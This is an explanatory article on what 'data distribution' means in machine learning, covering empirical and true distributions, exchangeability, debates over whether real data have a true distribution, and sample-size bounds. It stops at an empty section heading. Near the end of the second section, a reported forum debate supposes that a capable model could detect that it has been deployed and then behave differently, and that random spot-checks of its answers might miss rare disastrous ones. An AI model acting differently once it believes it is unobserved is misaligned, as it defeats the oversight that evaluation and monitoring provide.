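# The data distribution behind a training set, and why changing sources make it hard to describe

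## What is a data distribution, and how does a training set relate to it?

In machine learning, a data distribution is the probability distribution from which a dataset is assumed to come. For example, a program that detects skin cancer learns from a finite collection of photographs, its training set, but its makers want it to work on future photographs too. Learning theorists assume that the training photographs and the future ones are all draws from the same distribution.

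A probability distribution assigns every event (every set of possible outcomes) a number from 0 to 1, and assigns the set of all outcomes the number 1. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input with a correct answer called a label, and the outcome is the whole pair, such as a photograph with the label "malignant". The joint distribution over these pairs, $P(X,Y)$, covers how often each kind of photograph occurs, $P(X)$, and how likely each label is for a given photograph, $P(Y|X)$. A sample is a finite list of outcomes from the distribution, and theorists treat a dataset as a sample.

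A sample is usually assumed to be i.i.d., or independent and identically distributed. This means that every example comes from the same distribution, and that knowing some of the examples doesn't help in guessing the others. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, use the eligible voters of the United States as an example. An i.i.d. sample would require repeatedly picking a voter uniformly at random from the entire population. Real pollsters can't quite do this, since some voters are unreachable and others decline to answer, but the population is clear. Hardt and Recht's second example is a random sample of spoken English sentences, where it is hard even to say what the population is. They mostly set this problem aside after raising it, as learning theory commonly does.

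Many results need less than i.i.d. A sequence of examples is exchangeable if its joint probability stays the same under every reordering. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, write this as

$$(Z_1,\ldots,Z_n)\stackrel{d}{=}(Z_{\sigma(1)},\ldots,Z_{\sigma(n)}) \quad \text{for every permutation } \sigma,$$

where the sign in the middle means "has the same distribution as". An i.i.d. sample is always exchangeable. Cards from a shuffled deck are exchangeable too, although they are not independent: an ace that has gone to one player can't go to the next. Daily temperatures in Oslo from January to July are not exchangeable, because shuffling them destroys the warming trend.

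The dataset also has a distribution of its own. The empirical distribution puts weight $1/n$ on each of the $n$ examples:

$$\hat{P}_n=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_{Z_i}$$

Here $\delta_{Z_i}$ is a distribution with all its probability on the single value $Z_i$. The empirical probability of an event is the share of the examples that fall in it, so an example that occurs three times has weight $3/n$. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, given the empirical distribution of an exchangeable sample but not its order, each example is distributed as a random draw from that empirical distribution.

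### Sixty rolls of a loaded die

Take a die that shows a six with probability 0.25 and each of the other faces with probability 0.15. The underlying distribution is no mystery here, because the example stipulates it. Suppose that sixty rolls come out like this:

| Face | Probability | Rolls | Frequency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 7 | 0.117 | −0.033 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 11 | 0.183 | +0.033 |
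| 3 | 0.150 | 8 | 0.133 | −0.017 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 10 | 0.167 | +0.017 |
| 5 | 0.150 | 6 | 0.100 | −0.050 |
| 6 | 0.250 | 18 | 0.300 | +0.050 |

The frequency column is the empirical distribution. A common measure of how far it is from the true distribution is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. The difference is largest for the event made up of all the faces that came up more often than their probabilities would suggest, which here are 2, 4 and 6. The die gives that event a probability of 0.55, but it occurred in 39 of the 60 rolls, or 0.65, so the distance is 0.10.

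That is an ordinary result for sixty rolls, but it is larger than the distance between the loaded die and a fair one, which is only 0.083 (the extra probability on the six). By this measure, assuming a fair die would have described the loaded die better than using the observed frequencies. More rolls tend to bring the frequencies closer to the die's true probabilities, at a rate that depends on the number of possible outcomes.

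The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives probability. The die's support is its six faces, and after sixty rolls the empirical distribution has the same support. For a collection of photographs, however, the empirical distribution's support is just the photographs in the collection, and every other photograph has empirical probability zero. This causes trouble for generative models, which produce new images or text, sometimes in response to a condition such as a caption. *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) includes a theorem showing that the function that exactly minimizes the training loss is undefined for any condition absent from the dataset. A trained model's response to a new caption therefore can't come from the empirical distribution alone.

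### Training loss and population loss

A loss function puts a number on how bad a prediction is. A model's training loss is its average loss over the training set, and its population loss is its expected loss under the underlying distribution:

$$L_{\text{train}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{loss}(f(x_i),y_i), \qquad L_{\text{pop}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\text{loss}(f(X),Y)\right]$$

Many texts, including Hardt and Recht's, call these quantities the empirical risk and the risk. Training makes the training loss small, but the goal is a small population loss. Nobody can compute the population loss for real data because, as the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out, that would require exact knowledge of the distribution.

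The die example shows why the training loss is a poor substitute for the population loss. Suppose a gambler can bet on any three faces, with a loss of 1 if the bet fails and 0 if it succeeds. The gambler checks the sixty rolls and finds that 2, 4 and 6 would have won 39 times, the best record of all twenty possible bets. This bet has a training loss of 21/60, or 0.35, but a population loss of 0.45. Every bet that includes the six has the same population loss, so the gambler was right to pick the six but gained nothing by picking the 2 and the 4 over the 1, 3 and 5.

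The trouble comes from using the same rolls twice, once to choose the bet and once to grade it. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a textbook chapter, makes the general point: the model depends on the training examples, so its training error is in general a biased estimate of its error on the population. The remedy is to hold some examples back until the model is fixed. Grading a fixed model on fresh examples is only a matter of estimating an average. Sixty new rolls would cost the gambler 0.45 per roll on average, give or take some luck. (If the gambler then tries a dozen bets on the new rolls and keeps the winner, the old problem is back.)

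Practitioners usually choose the held-out examples at random. Splitting by date or by hospital instead could put different kinds of examples in the two parts. A random split makes the held-out part resemble the rest of the collection, but it can't make the collection resemble data from outside it. Dive into Deep Learning warns that if we drop the i.i.d. assumption and allow the distribution to shift between training and testing, we can't conclude anything about generalization without some further assumption.

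### Sources that change

A stationary source is one whose statistical behavior stays the same over time, like a die that is never replaced or altered. Drift is change over time in a source's distribution. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, write $\mathcal{D}_i$ for the distribution behind the example at time $i$, and say that drift occurs when $\mathcal{D}_i\neq\mathcal{D}_j$ for two times $i$ and $j$. They note that ordinary machine learning assumes the process generating the data stays the same through training, testing and deployment. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) generalizes "time" so that it can also stand for a location or for one computer in a network, and defines drift as statistical dependence between the data and this generalized time.

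A mixture combines several distributions with fixed weights. If a dealer tosses a fair coin before each roll to choose between the loaded die and a fair one, the rolls follow a mixture in which a six has a probability of about 0.21. The distribution of one part of a dataset is called a sub-distribution. In this example, the rolls from each die have their own sub-distribution. Developers of language models routinely work with mixtures. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) discusses their training data as a set of domains, each with a weight.

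Suppose another dealer rolls the loaded die thirty times and then quietly switches to the fair one for good. On average, both dealers should get 12.5 sixes in sixty rolls, and their expected counts for the other faces also match. But on the next roll, the first dealer's chance of a six is still about 0.21, while the second dealer's is now 0.167. The evidence for the switch is in the order of the rolls, which the empirical distribution does not record.

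### Three things that people call "the data distribution"

Sometimes "data distribution" means the empirical distribution, which is how often each value occurs in the dataset. Anyone who has the data can inspect this, even for a very large dataset. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) counted which tokens (words or pieces of words) follow given strings in the Pile, a large text corpus, and compared their frequencies with the predictions of the Pythia language models, which were trained on it. For a fifth of the strings tested, the total variation distance between frequencies and predictions was at most 0.0056. The counts also show that strings of twenty or more tokens seldom recur, except inside longer duplicated passages. If a string occurs only once, the empirical distribution gives probability 1 to the token that followed it.

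Outsiders often can't count what is in a training set. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) sorts chess positions by how close they are to a language model's training data. Because the training corpora are proprietary, the paper uses a public database of master games as a substitute.

More often, at least in theoretical work, the phrase means the process that is supposed to have produced the dataset, which is the die rather than the sixty rolls. It is also called the true distribution or the data-generating distribution. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) writes it as $p_{\text{data}}$ and notes that it "is never available directly". *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) argues that no such distribution exists in the social world.

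People sometimes also use "data distribution" to mean the target distribution, which is the distribution of inputs a model will meet in use. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) uses $P$ for the source distribution behind the training set and $Q$ for the target distribution behind the test set, and refers to a difference between them as distribution shift. However, a test set need not look like real use. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes testing from deployment, where the true label is typically missing when the model makes its prediction, and notes that training data and deployment data need not represent the same population. The target distribution is even harder to specify for language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes the users' goals and the form of the interaction in it, and notes that it does not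 stay fixed.

Published definitions switch between these meanings, sometimes within a page. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), first defines a data distribution as "the arrangement of data values in a dataset", which is the empirical distribution. A few sentences later, it describes the distribution as a mathematical function that gives the probability of any observation in the sample space, including observations that the dataset lacks. Its formal section does separate an unknown true distribution from an empirical one, but it describes the empirical one as smaller in number, as if the true distribution were a larger dataset.

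This change in meaning causes a problem when Tamang and colleagues discuss out-of-distribution data, meaning data that do not come from the reference distribution, here the one behind the training set. They sensibly define it by a difference between the training and test distributions. But they then describe it as a case where the true and empirical distributions differ, which is almost always true of a finite sample. The empirical distribution of the sixty rolls was 0.10 away from the die's true distribution, even though the die had not changed.

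The term "training distribution" is ambiguous in the same way. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* uses it for the distribution from which the training set came, while *Resolving Memorization in Empirical Diffusion Model for Manifold Data in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2025) uses "the training data distribution" for the empirical distribution of the samples. An image generator that reproduces the training distribution perfectly has learned everything there was to learn in the first sense, but in the second it has memorized its training images and can produce nothing else. Makin (2022) avoids the ambiguity in *An Introduction to Modern Statistical Learning* by always using "data distribution" to mean "the true source in the world of our samples", and remarks that the literature often uses it to mean the sample itself.

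Classical theory doesn't distinguish the source from the target because it assumes they are the same. Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning*, point out that this assumption is often implicit. They give the training data and the queries a model must answer separate distributions and don't require the two to be related, though they add that the problem is solvable only if the distributions are related in some way.

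Of these three things, we can inspect only the spread of values in the dataset. The probabilities in the process behind a real dataset are not written down anywhere, and most of the inputs a model will receive in use do not exist yet. We have to infer anything we say about either from examples already collected. That inference needs a justification, and the distribution it is meant to describe may not always exist.

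## Does real data have a true distribution behind it?

A die is a physical object that hardly changes between rolls, so it makes sense to treat its probabilities as properties of the die. It is less clear what the distribution behind ten years of loan applications would be a property of. Statisticians have argued about this for a century, and the answer affects what can be concluded from a dataset of any size.

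### Fisher's infinite population

In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922), the British statistician Ronald Fisher gave what became the standard answer. He described the purpose of statistics as the reduction of data, which means replacing more numbers than anyone can take in with a few that keep the relevant information. To do this, the statistician constructs "a hypothetical infinite population" and treats the data as a random sample from it. A few parameters, such as a mean and a standard deviation, describe this population completely, and the statistician estimates them from the data.

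Fisher's example was a die. If a five has a probability of one-sixth, then fives would make up exactly one-sixth of an imaginary, infinite set of throws "with the die in its original condition". It doesn't follow that six real throws will contain exactly one five, or that six million will contain exactly a million. Fisher pointed out that this definition doesn't assume that the real die will never wear out.

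Fisher saw "no falsehood" in treating any set of independent measurements as a random sample from an infinite population, made up of all the numbers that the same "matrix of causal conditions" would produce. On this account, it is hard to deny that an underlying distribution exists. The remaining question is "Of what population is this a random sample?", which Fisher thought every practical statistician must ask often.

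That question usually has a decent answer for repeated measurements with one laboratory instrument. It is harder to answer for the skin cancer photographs from the previous section, because their causal conditions include the cameras, the clinics' referral habits and patients' willingness to share pictures. Holding all of these fixed gives one hypothetical population, and letting the cameras vary gives another. Fisher's argument implies that the photographs are a random sample from some population, but it may not be one that anyone wants to know about. The argument also applies only to independent measurements, and two photographs of the same mole are not independent.

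Fisher left the mathematical form of the population to the practical statistician, who has to choose among forms "which we know how to handle" and can then test how well the choice fits the data. Such a test can expose a bad choice, but it can't identify one population as the true one, because many different populations will pass. Fisher (1925) later conceded in *Theory of statistical estimation* that the infinite hypothetical population "requires a more precise logical specification than is contained in that phrase".

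### De Finetti's coins

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought there was no true distribution to specify. *From evidence to understanding* (Hand, 2015), a commentary on Fisher's 1922 paper, quotes his slogan, "probability does not exist". On this view, a probability is a person's degree of belief, not a property of the world. The person's beliefs must still be coherent, meaning they can't lead the person to accept bets that look acceptable individually but together guarantee a loss. In his 1974 preface, which Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part IV)* reproduces, de Finetti wrote that attempts to find firmer foundations had "only served to generate confusion and obscurity".

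If probabilities are only opinions, it isn't obvious why the frequencies in a dataset should have any influence on them. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, credits exchangeability with filling this gap between frequency and belief. To judge a sequence exchangeable is to regard its order as irrelevant. De Finetti proved that this judgment has a surprisingly strong consequence, known as his representation theorem. In the words of Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, exchangeable beliefs over infinite yes-or-no sequences are "mixtures of independent coin tossing experiments". In symbols, if $X_i$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, then there is a distribution $\mu$ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every $n$,

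$$P(X_1=x_1,\ldots,X_n=x_n)=\int_0^1 \theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}\,d\mu(\theta), \qquad s=x_1+\cdots+x_n$$

Someone who judges the sequence exchangeable therefore has the same beliefs about it as someone who thinks it comes from repeated tosses of a coin with an unknown chance $\theta$ of a yes, and who assigns $\theta$ the probability distribution $\mu$.

Suppose a dealer uses the same die for every roll. It is either the loaded die from the previous section, which shows a six with probability 0.25, or a fair one, and an observer thinks the two equally likely. Here $\mu$ puts half its weight on 0.25 and half on 1/6, so the observer gives a six on the first roll a probability of 0.208. If a six comes up, the probability that the die is loaded rises to 0.6, and the probability of a second six rises to 0.217. After the sixty rolls in the previous section's table, eighteen of which were sixes,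 the observer is about 95% sure that the die is loaded and gives a six on the next roll a probability of 0.246. Another observer, who at first thought there was only a 10% chance that the die was loaded, would now be 66% sure and give the next six a probability of 0.222. De Finetti would not call either of them wrong, but the rolls have made both more confident that the die is loaded.

These observers judge the rolls to be exchangeable but not independent, so they can use earlier rolls to predict later ones. Someone who already knew the die's probabilities and judged the rolls i.i.d. would learn nothing about later rolls from earlier ones. When a textbook describes data as "i.i.d. from an unknown distribution", a follower of de Finetti can read this as a judgment of exchangeability plus an opinion about $\theta$. This reading leaves the mathematics unchanged and doesn't require $\theta$ to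 be a fact about the world.

The theorem requires an infinite sequence. The shuffled deck from the previous section is finite, and drawing one ace makes another less likely. No mixture of coin tosses can describe this, because in such a mixture a success never lowers the chance of the next one. Patients and loan applicants are also finite in number, but with millions of them the difference from a mixture is often slight.

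A more serious worry is that a judgment of exchangeability can be coherent and still be a bad one. Someone could coherently treat Oslo's temperatures from January to July as exchangeable, and would forecast badly. Hand notes that a coherent argument from incorrect premises is of limited value, and adds that statisticians too often choose their prior opinions for mathematical convenience. Still, de Finetti replaced a question about an invisible distribution with a question about whether order matters, which people with dated records can at least investigate.

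### Which people, and which years?

Some machine learning researchers want to do without the distribution too, at least when the data are about people. In *Machine Learning Without True Probabilities*, a workshop paper at the ICML conference, Höltgen and Williamson argue that people construct probabilities rather than discover them. They make the case more fully in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, which appeared in 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They accept that a model can predict fairly well who will repay a loan, but they object to the idea that it does so by approximating a true distribution.

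Höltgen and Williamson start by looking for a true distribution. Suppose the task is to predict whether people in the United States with certain attributes will commit a crime within the next year. The most concrete candidate is the empirical distribution of the whole population, meaning complete records for everyone in the country over, say, ten or twenty years. The actual dataset would then be a sample from these records. But the choice of period matters. If only a few people have a given set of attributes, the share of them who commit a crime can differ considerably between the ten-year and twenty-year records, and we can't determine from the data which period is right. Höltgen and Williamson ask whether the exact day or second at which the period starts or ends might matter too.

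They tested this on income data from the US census. For each of the four largest states, they trained one model on data from 2017 and another on data from 2014 to 2017, then used both to make predictions for 2018. With carefully tuned models, around 10% of the predictions differed by at least 10%. The two models were about equally accurate, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer one choice of years to the other. This is some evidence against a single true distribution, but it isn't conclusive, because the four-year model also had more training data and both models could be imperfect estimates of the same distribution.

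The credit example is harder to dismiss. Suppose that among millions of borrowers, only three share a certain combination of attributes, all favorable, including a very high income, and two of the three happened to default. In the empirical distribution of the population, the probability of default given these attributes is exactly 2/3. A sensible lender would want a model to learn the general pattern that people with high incomes tend to repay, rather than this number, which one more such borrower would change to 1/2 or 3/4.

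Timing makes the problem worse, because the population has to include both the borrowers in the training data and the future borrowers the model is for. If the two who defaulted are in the training data, only the person who repaid is left to predict, and the "true" default probability of 2/3 is a poor guide to that case. Standard theory does not account for this because it treats examples as draws with replacement, as if the same borrower could come up again, whereas a lender works through the population without replacement.

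One could reply that the true probability is the ratio we would see if the same circumstances produced infinitely many borrowers like these three, not the ratio among the three themselves. That is Fisher's hypothetical population again, and it brings back the question of which circumstances to hold fixed, which seems to be the main difficulty. The distribution of an actual population is definite, but its finer details depend on who happened to be there. Such accidents average out in an imaginary population, but no record could show which imaginary population is the right one.

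The choice of attributes raises the same difficulty. We usually take a person's risk of lung cancer to be the rate among people like them, but that rate depends on whether "like them" covers age, smoking, diet or country. With enough attributes, the group contains only that person. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Höltgen and Williamson think that talk of true distributions does practical harm. When critics objected to a model that the Austrian public employment service had developed to help allocate job training, the service answered that its predictions followed "the real chances on the labour market as far as possible". If such real chances existed, a low average error would suggest that the model was close to them, and the designers' choices would need little further defense. But models with nearly the same average error can disagree about individuals. Höltgen and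 Williamson cite work on credit, rearrest and medical data in which predictions for the same person often differed by 20 to 40 percentage points. The usual view is that at most one of these models is close to the person's true chance. Höltgen and Williamson deny that such a true chance exists, so they think whoever picks the model has to justify the choice in some other way.

### Counting draws instead of assuming a distribution

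The classical explanation of why machine learning works assumes that there is a distribution to learn. It relies on a theorem by the mathematician Vladimir Vapnik, which limits how far a model's training loss is likely to be from its population loss when the examples are i.i.d. Höltgen and Williamson prove a version of the theorem that doesn't use a distribution.

Take a finite collection of $l+k$ data points with yes-or-no labels. Pick $l$ of them as the training set and leave the other $k$, with $k$ at least as large as $l$. Then take a class of models with VC dimension $h$. (The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of points for which some model in the class can match every possible labeling.) Each model $\alpha$ has an error rate $v_{tr}(\alpha)$ on the training set and $u'(\alpha)$ on the points left over. Now consider every possible way of picking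 the training set, and let $\mu$ stand for the share of these draws that have a given property (it has nothing to do with de Finetti's $\mu$). As long as $l>2/\epsilon$,

$$\mu\left[\sup_{\alpha}\left|u'(\alpha)-v_{tr}(\alpha)\right|>\epsilon\right]<9\,\frac{(2l)^h}{h!}\,e^{-\epsilon^2 l/4}$$

The left side is the share of draws in which at least one model's two error rates differ by more than $\epsilon$.

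The proof follows Vapnik's, and every step is a matter of counting combinations. Suppose a training set is misleading, so that some model's error rate on it is far from its error rate on the remaining points. If we draw a test set of $l$ points from the remainder, then for at least half of the possible test sets, the model's test error will differ from its training error by more than $\epsilon/2$. So it is enough to count the ways of splitting $2l$ points into two halves on which some model has very different error rates. A class of models with a limited VC dimension can produce only a limited number of answer patterns on $2l$ points. For any one pattern, few splits put far more errors in one half than in the other, just as few orderings of a deck put nearly all the red cards in the top half.

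The bound drops sharply as the training set grows. With a VC dimension of 10 and a gap of 0.1, it is 0.99 for 40,000 training points, which is useless, and about one in eight billion for 50,000.

So for any fixed collection of points, wherever they came from, nearly all large training sets are good, but the one someone actually has may not be. Höltgen and Williamson note that treating all draws as equally probable would turn the share of good sets into a probability, but that this would be an additional assumption, a form of exchangeability. That assumption is doubtful when the training set is the past and the remaining points are the future. The $l$ earliest points are just one of an astronomical number of possible draws, and if the world changed in the meantime, there is no reason to expect that draw to be typical. The finite version replaces an assumption about an unseen distribution with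 one about how the data were picked, which seems like progress to me only in that the second assumption is easier to investigate.

### What one bad draw can cost

Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, found an exact expression for the damage that a bad draw does to the simplest of estimates, an average. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, considers a population of $N$ people, each with a fixed value $G$, such as 1 for supporting a candidate and 0 for not supporting one. Let $R$ be 1 for the $n$ people who end up in the dataset and 0 for everyone else. Then

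$$\bar{G}_n-\bar{G}_N=\rho_{R,G}\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma_G$$

The left side is the sample mean minus the population mean. On the right, $\rho_{R,G}$ is the correlation across the population between being in the dataset and having a high value, and $\sigma_G$ is the population's standard deviation. A positive correlation means people with high values are overrepresented, so the sample mean is too high.

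The identity follows from writing the sample mean as the population average of $R\times G$ divided by the population average of $R$, which is $f=n/N$. Subtracting the population mean leaves the covariance of $R$ and $G$, divided by $f$. That covariance is the correlation of $R$ and $G$ times their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Dividing this by $f$ gives $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, the square root in the identity. Meng stresses that the derivation is algebra and needs no probabilistic assumption, though the recorded values must be correct. People who reject underlying distributions can therefore use the identity too.

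Take a population of 100 million, a dataset of 1 million and a correlation of 0.005:

$$0.005\times\sqrt{\frac{99{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}}\times\sigma_G\approx 0.05\,\sigma_G$$

A simple random sample of $m$ people has a typical error of about $\sigma_G/\sqrt{m}$, which equals $0.05\,\sigma_G$ when $m$ is about 400, so the million records are about as accurate as 400 random draws.

Even a correlation of 0.005 between being in the dataset and answering yes to a question can make a confidence interval miss the true value. If half the population would answer yes, this correlation means that the dataset includes 1.05% of the people who would say yes and 0.95% of those who would say no, so 52.5% of the sample says yes. An analyst who mistakes it for a random sample will report a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52.4% to 52.6%, about fifty standard errors away from the true value of 50%.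 In a genuine random sample from this population, the correlation would typically be around 0.0001.

Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large 2016 election survey and supporting Donald Trump. At that level, responses from 1% of eligible American voters, or 2.3 million people, would be as informative as a random sample of about 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the analysis for the 2024 election, using a survey of 60,000 people matched to the adult population on traits such as gender and race. The correlation for Trump voters was still −0.0030 after an adjustment for turnout. Without that adjustment, the effective sample size was between 12 and 22 in every state. California's 4,035 respondents were as informative as a random sample of 13, and Wyoming's 88 were as informative as a random sample of 17.

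Nobody can estimate the correlation from the dataset alone, because everyone in the dataset has $R=1$. Meng and Chooi could calculate it only because they knew the true vote shares from the election results. Chooi also tried correcting the 2024 survey with the correlation from 2016, which cut the typical error in the estimates of Trump's state vote shares from 13 percentage points to 5. That worked because the two elections had similar correlations, and Chooi warns that future elections may not.

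The same arithmetic applies to a model's test score if $G$ is a fixed model's loss on each person. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 10% of the population, and the people it gets wrong are slightly less likely to be in the test data, with a correlation of −0.005. In the example above, a test set of a million people would give an error rate of about 8.5%. Most machine learning datasets have no equivalent of an election result to reveal the mistake.

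### Where the idea still works

Höltgen and Williamson allow that a data-generating distribution can be a useful idealization in very stable settings, such as gambling devices and pseudo-random number generators. They borrow the philosopher Michael Strevens's explanation that gambling probabilities seem objective because they remain stable as more information comes in. Learning the croupier's name or the day of the week doesn't change the odds at roulette, whereas learning a borrower's occupation may well change the odds of default.

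Many statisticians would defend the idealization more widely. Hand describes the modern attitude as treating a model as just a model, so that several models may work equally well without any of them being right. Höltgen and Williamson reply that we need to know how a model is wrong to anticipate when it will fail. Both sides would use a fixed distribution for roulette, and neither believes that one literally governs loan defaults. They differ over whether researchers should assume stability by default or argue for it in each case.

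A distribution can also exist because someone created it. If a hospital numbers the patients in its register and has a computer pick a thousand at random, the procedure fixes the probability of every possible sample. The distribution behind each single draw is the empirical distribution of the register. Meng makes the same point about random sampling in general, but adds that researchers can seldom record everyone they pick, except in computer simulations. Machine learning developers don't have this problem when they pick documents at random from a stored collection, because they can record every document they pick. They therefore know exactly what distribution the documents came from. But this doesn't tell them how the collection came about, or what documents people will write next year.

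Two AI safety researchers debated on an online forum how much this matters. One had argued that, for any dataset and any new example, there is a distribution that could have produced the dataset and that gives the new example any probability you choose. In this view, no test can show that the example came from the same distribution as the dataset, and a model does well on new data partly because its training method happens to favor the right distributions over the countless others that fit. The other researcher agreed that datasets don't come labeled with true distributions and that nobody can justify one afterwards, but considered this unimportant for i.i.d. data, because a model with the wrong built-in preferences would do badly on held-out examples and nobody would deploy it.

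That reply depends on the held-out examples resembling the ones the model will encounter in use, and both researchers accepted that real data are never perfectly i.i.d. One reason is that deployment comes after training. A capable model might detect the difference, for instance by noticing that someone has since factored a famous large number, and behave differently from then on.

The first researcher proposed to keep checking a random sample of the model's answers while it is in use. The other pointed out that this amounts to creating i.i.d. samples and applying the usual theorem to them. Because the checked answers are chosen at random, they are representative of all the answers given in that period, even if the training data came from somewhere else. The guarantee covers only average behavior, so the checks could still miss a rare but disastrous answer.

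## Can the distribution be recovered from the training set?

Suppose, despite the doubts in the previous section, that there is one fixed distribution and every example is an independent draw from it. How much we can learn about it from a sample still depends on what each example is. Ten thousand draws are plenty if each example is a single number, but far too few if each is a photograph.

### One number per example

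Take an i.i.d. sample of 10,000 household incomes. The cumulative distribution function $F(x)$ is the probability that a household earns at most $x$, and $\hat{F}_n(x)$ is the share of sampled households that do. For any one threshold chosen in advance, the law of large numbers guarantees that the share approaches the probability as the sample grows. In 1933, the mathematicians Valery Glivenko and Francesco Cantelli showed that this happens at all thresholds together. With probability 1,

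$$\sup_x\left|\hat{F}_n(x)-F(x)\right|\to 0$$

To see why, suppose for simplicity that no single income has a positive probability, and pick 99 thresholds that divide the households into a hundred equally probable groups. With enough data, the share of the sample at or below each threshold will be very close to the true probability. Between neighboring thresholds $F$ rises by 0.01, and neither $F$ nor the sample share falls as income increases, so the error there can exceed the error at the thresholds by at most 0.01. Using more thresholds makes this extra error as small as we like.

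The Glivenko–Cantelli theorem doesn't give a sample size. In 1956, Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz found a bound that does, but left a constant in it unspecified. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, proved that the constant can be 2 and no smaller:

$$P\left(\sup_x\left|\hat{F}_n(x)-F(x)\right|>\epsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

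For 10,000 households, the right side equals 0.05 when $\epsilon$ is 0.0136. So we can be 95% confident that the sample share is within 1.36 percentage points of the true share at every threshold, whatever the distribution of incomes. The margin for a single threshold would be up to 0.98 points, so covering all of them adds little to the margin. Halving the error takes four times as much data.

This guarantee is for events of the form "at most $x$", and no guarantee could cover every event. Wang and Lim (2025), in *Glivenko-Cantelli for f-divergence*, give the example of a sample from a normal distribution. The event that a value is one of the $n$ values in the sample has empirical probability 1 but true probability 0, because a continuous distribution gives no probability to a finite set of values. The total variation distance between the empirical and true distributions is therefore 1,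 the maximum, however large the sample gets.

The two kinds of event differ in their VC dimension, the measure of flexibility from the previous section. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, but finite sets of values have an infinite one, because a finite set can pick out any part of any sample. As Wang and Lim recount, Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved that if a class of events has a finite VC dimension, the errors vanish for all the events in it together.

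An analyst could replace each data point with a small bump and add the bumps into a smooth curve, which usually brings the total variation distance below 1. But *Consistent Density Estimation Under Discrete Mixture Models* (2021) notes the well-known result that for any density estimation method and any rate of improvement, however slow, there is some density for which the method's expected error shrinks more slowly. Without further assumptions, an analyst therefore can't name a sample size that is sure to be large enough.

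### A list of possible outcomes

Total variation distance is more useful when the outcomes form a list, like the faces of a die. With $k$ possible outcomes and $n$ draws, the expected distance between the empirical and true distributions is at most of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. Mazzetto (2024) describes this bound as folklore in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*. The bound is tight when the outcomes are about equally likely, and the distance is then typically around $0.4\sqrt{k/n}$ once $n$ is much larger than $k$. For sixty rolls of the loaded die from the first section, the expected distance is about 0.11, close to the 0.10 in that example. Reducing it to 0.01 would take nearly 8,000 rolls.

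The number of possible outcomes grows quickly when each outcome combines simpler ones. Suppose a language had 50,000 equally common words. Estimating their probabilities to within a distance of 0.05 would take about 3.2 million draws. These words form 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and if the pairs were equally common too, the same accuracy would take about 160 billion draws.

Real words are far from equally common, which helps. Mazzetto quotes a sharper result by Daniel Berend and Aryeh Kontorovich, in which the expected distance is at most

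$$\Lambda_n(P)=\sum_{i:\,p_i<1/n}p_i+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{i:\,p_i\ge 1/n}\sqrt{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$. The expected distance is also at least $\Lambda_n(P)/8-1/(4\sqrt{n})$, so the bound is never too pessimistic by much more than a constant factor. The first sum covers outcomes so rare that we expect to see each of them less than once. Their whole probability counts as error, because a sample of this size can't separate one rare outcome from another. The second sum is the ordinary sampling error for everything else.

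Suppose ten products each make up 9% of an online shop's sales, and a million others share the remaining 10% equally. With 10,000 sales, $\sqrt{k/n}$ is about 10, which is useless as a bound because the distance can't exceed 1. The sharper bound is 0.13, of which 0.10 comes from the rare products and 0.03 from the popular ones. More sales would soon reduce the 0.03, but the 0.10 would remain until there were about ten million sales.

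The shop's owner doesn't know these probabilities, and so can't calculate $\Lambda_n$. Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer (2020), in *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support*, found a bound that uses only the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the distance is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_i\sqrt{\hat{p}_i}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the share of the sample with outcome $i$. In a typical sample of 10,000 sales, the ten popular products would contribute 0.03 to the first term, and about a thousand rare products that sold once would contribute 0.10. The second term is 0.04 for 95% confidence. The owner could therefore say that the observed frequencies are within about 0.17 of the true distribution, without knowing how many products exist. Cohen and colleagues prove that no other estimate with a bound of this kind can do better by more than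 a constant factor.

If every example in a dataset is different, as in most collections of photographs, the first term is exactly 1 and the bound is useless. This reflects a real limit rather than a weakness of the method, because without repeats the empirical distribution may be as far from the true one as two distributions can be.

### Many dimensions

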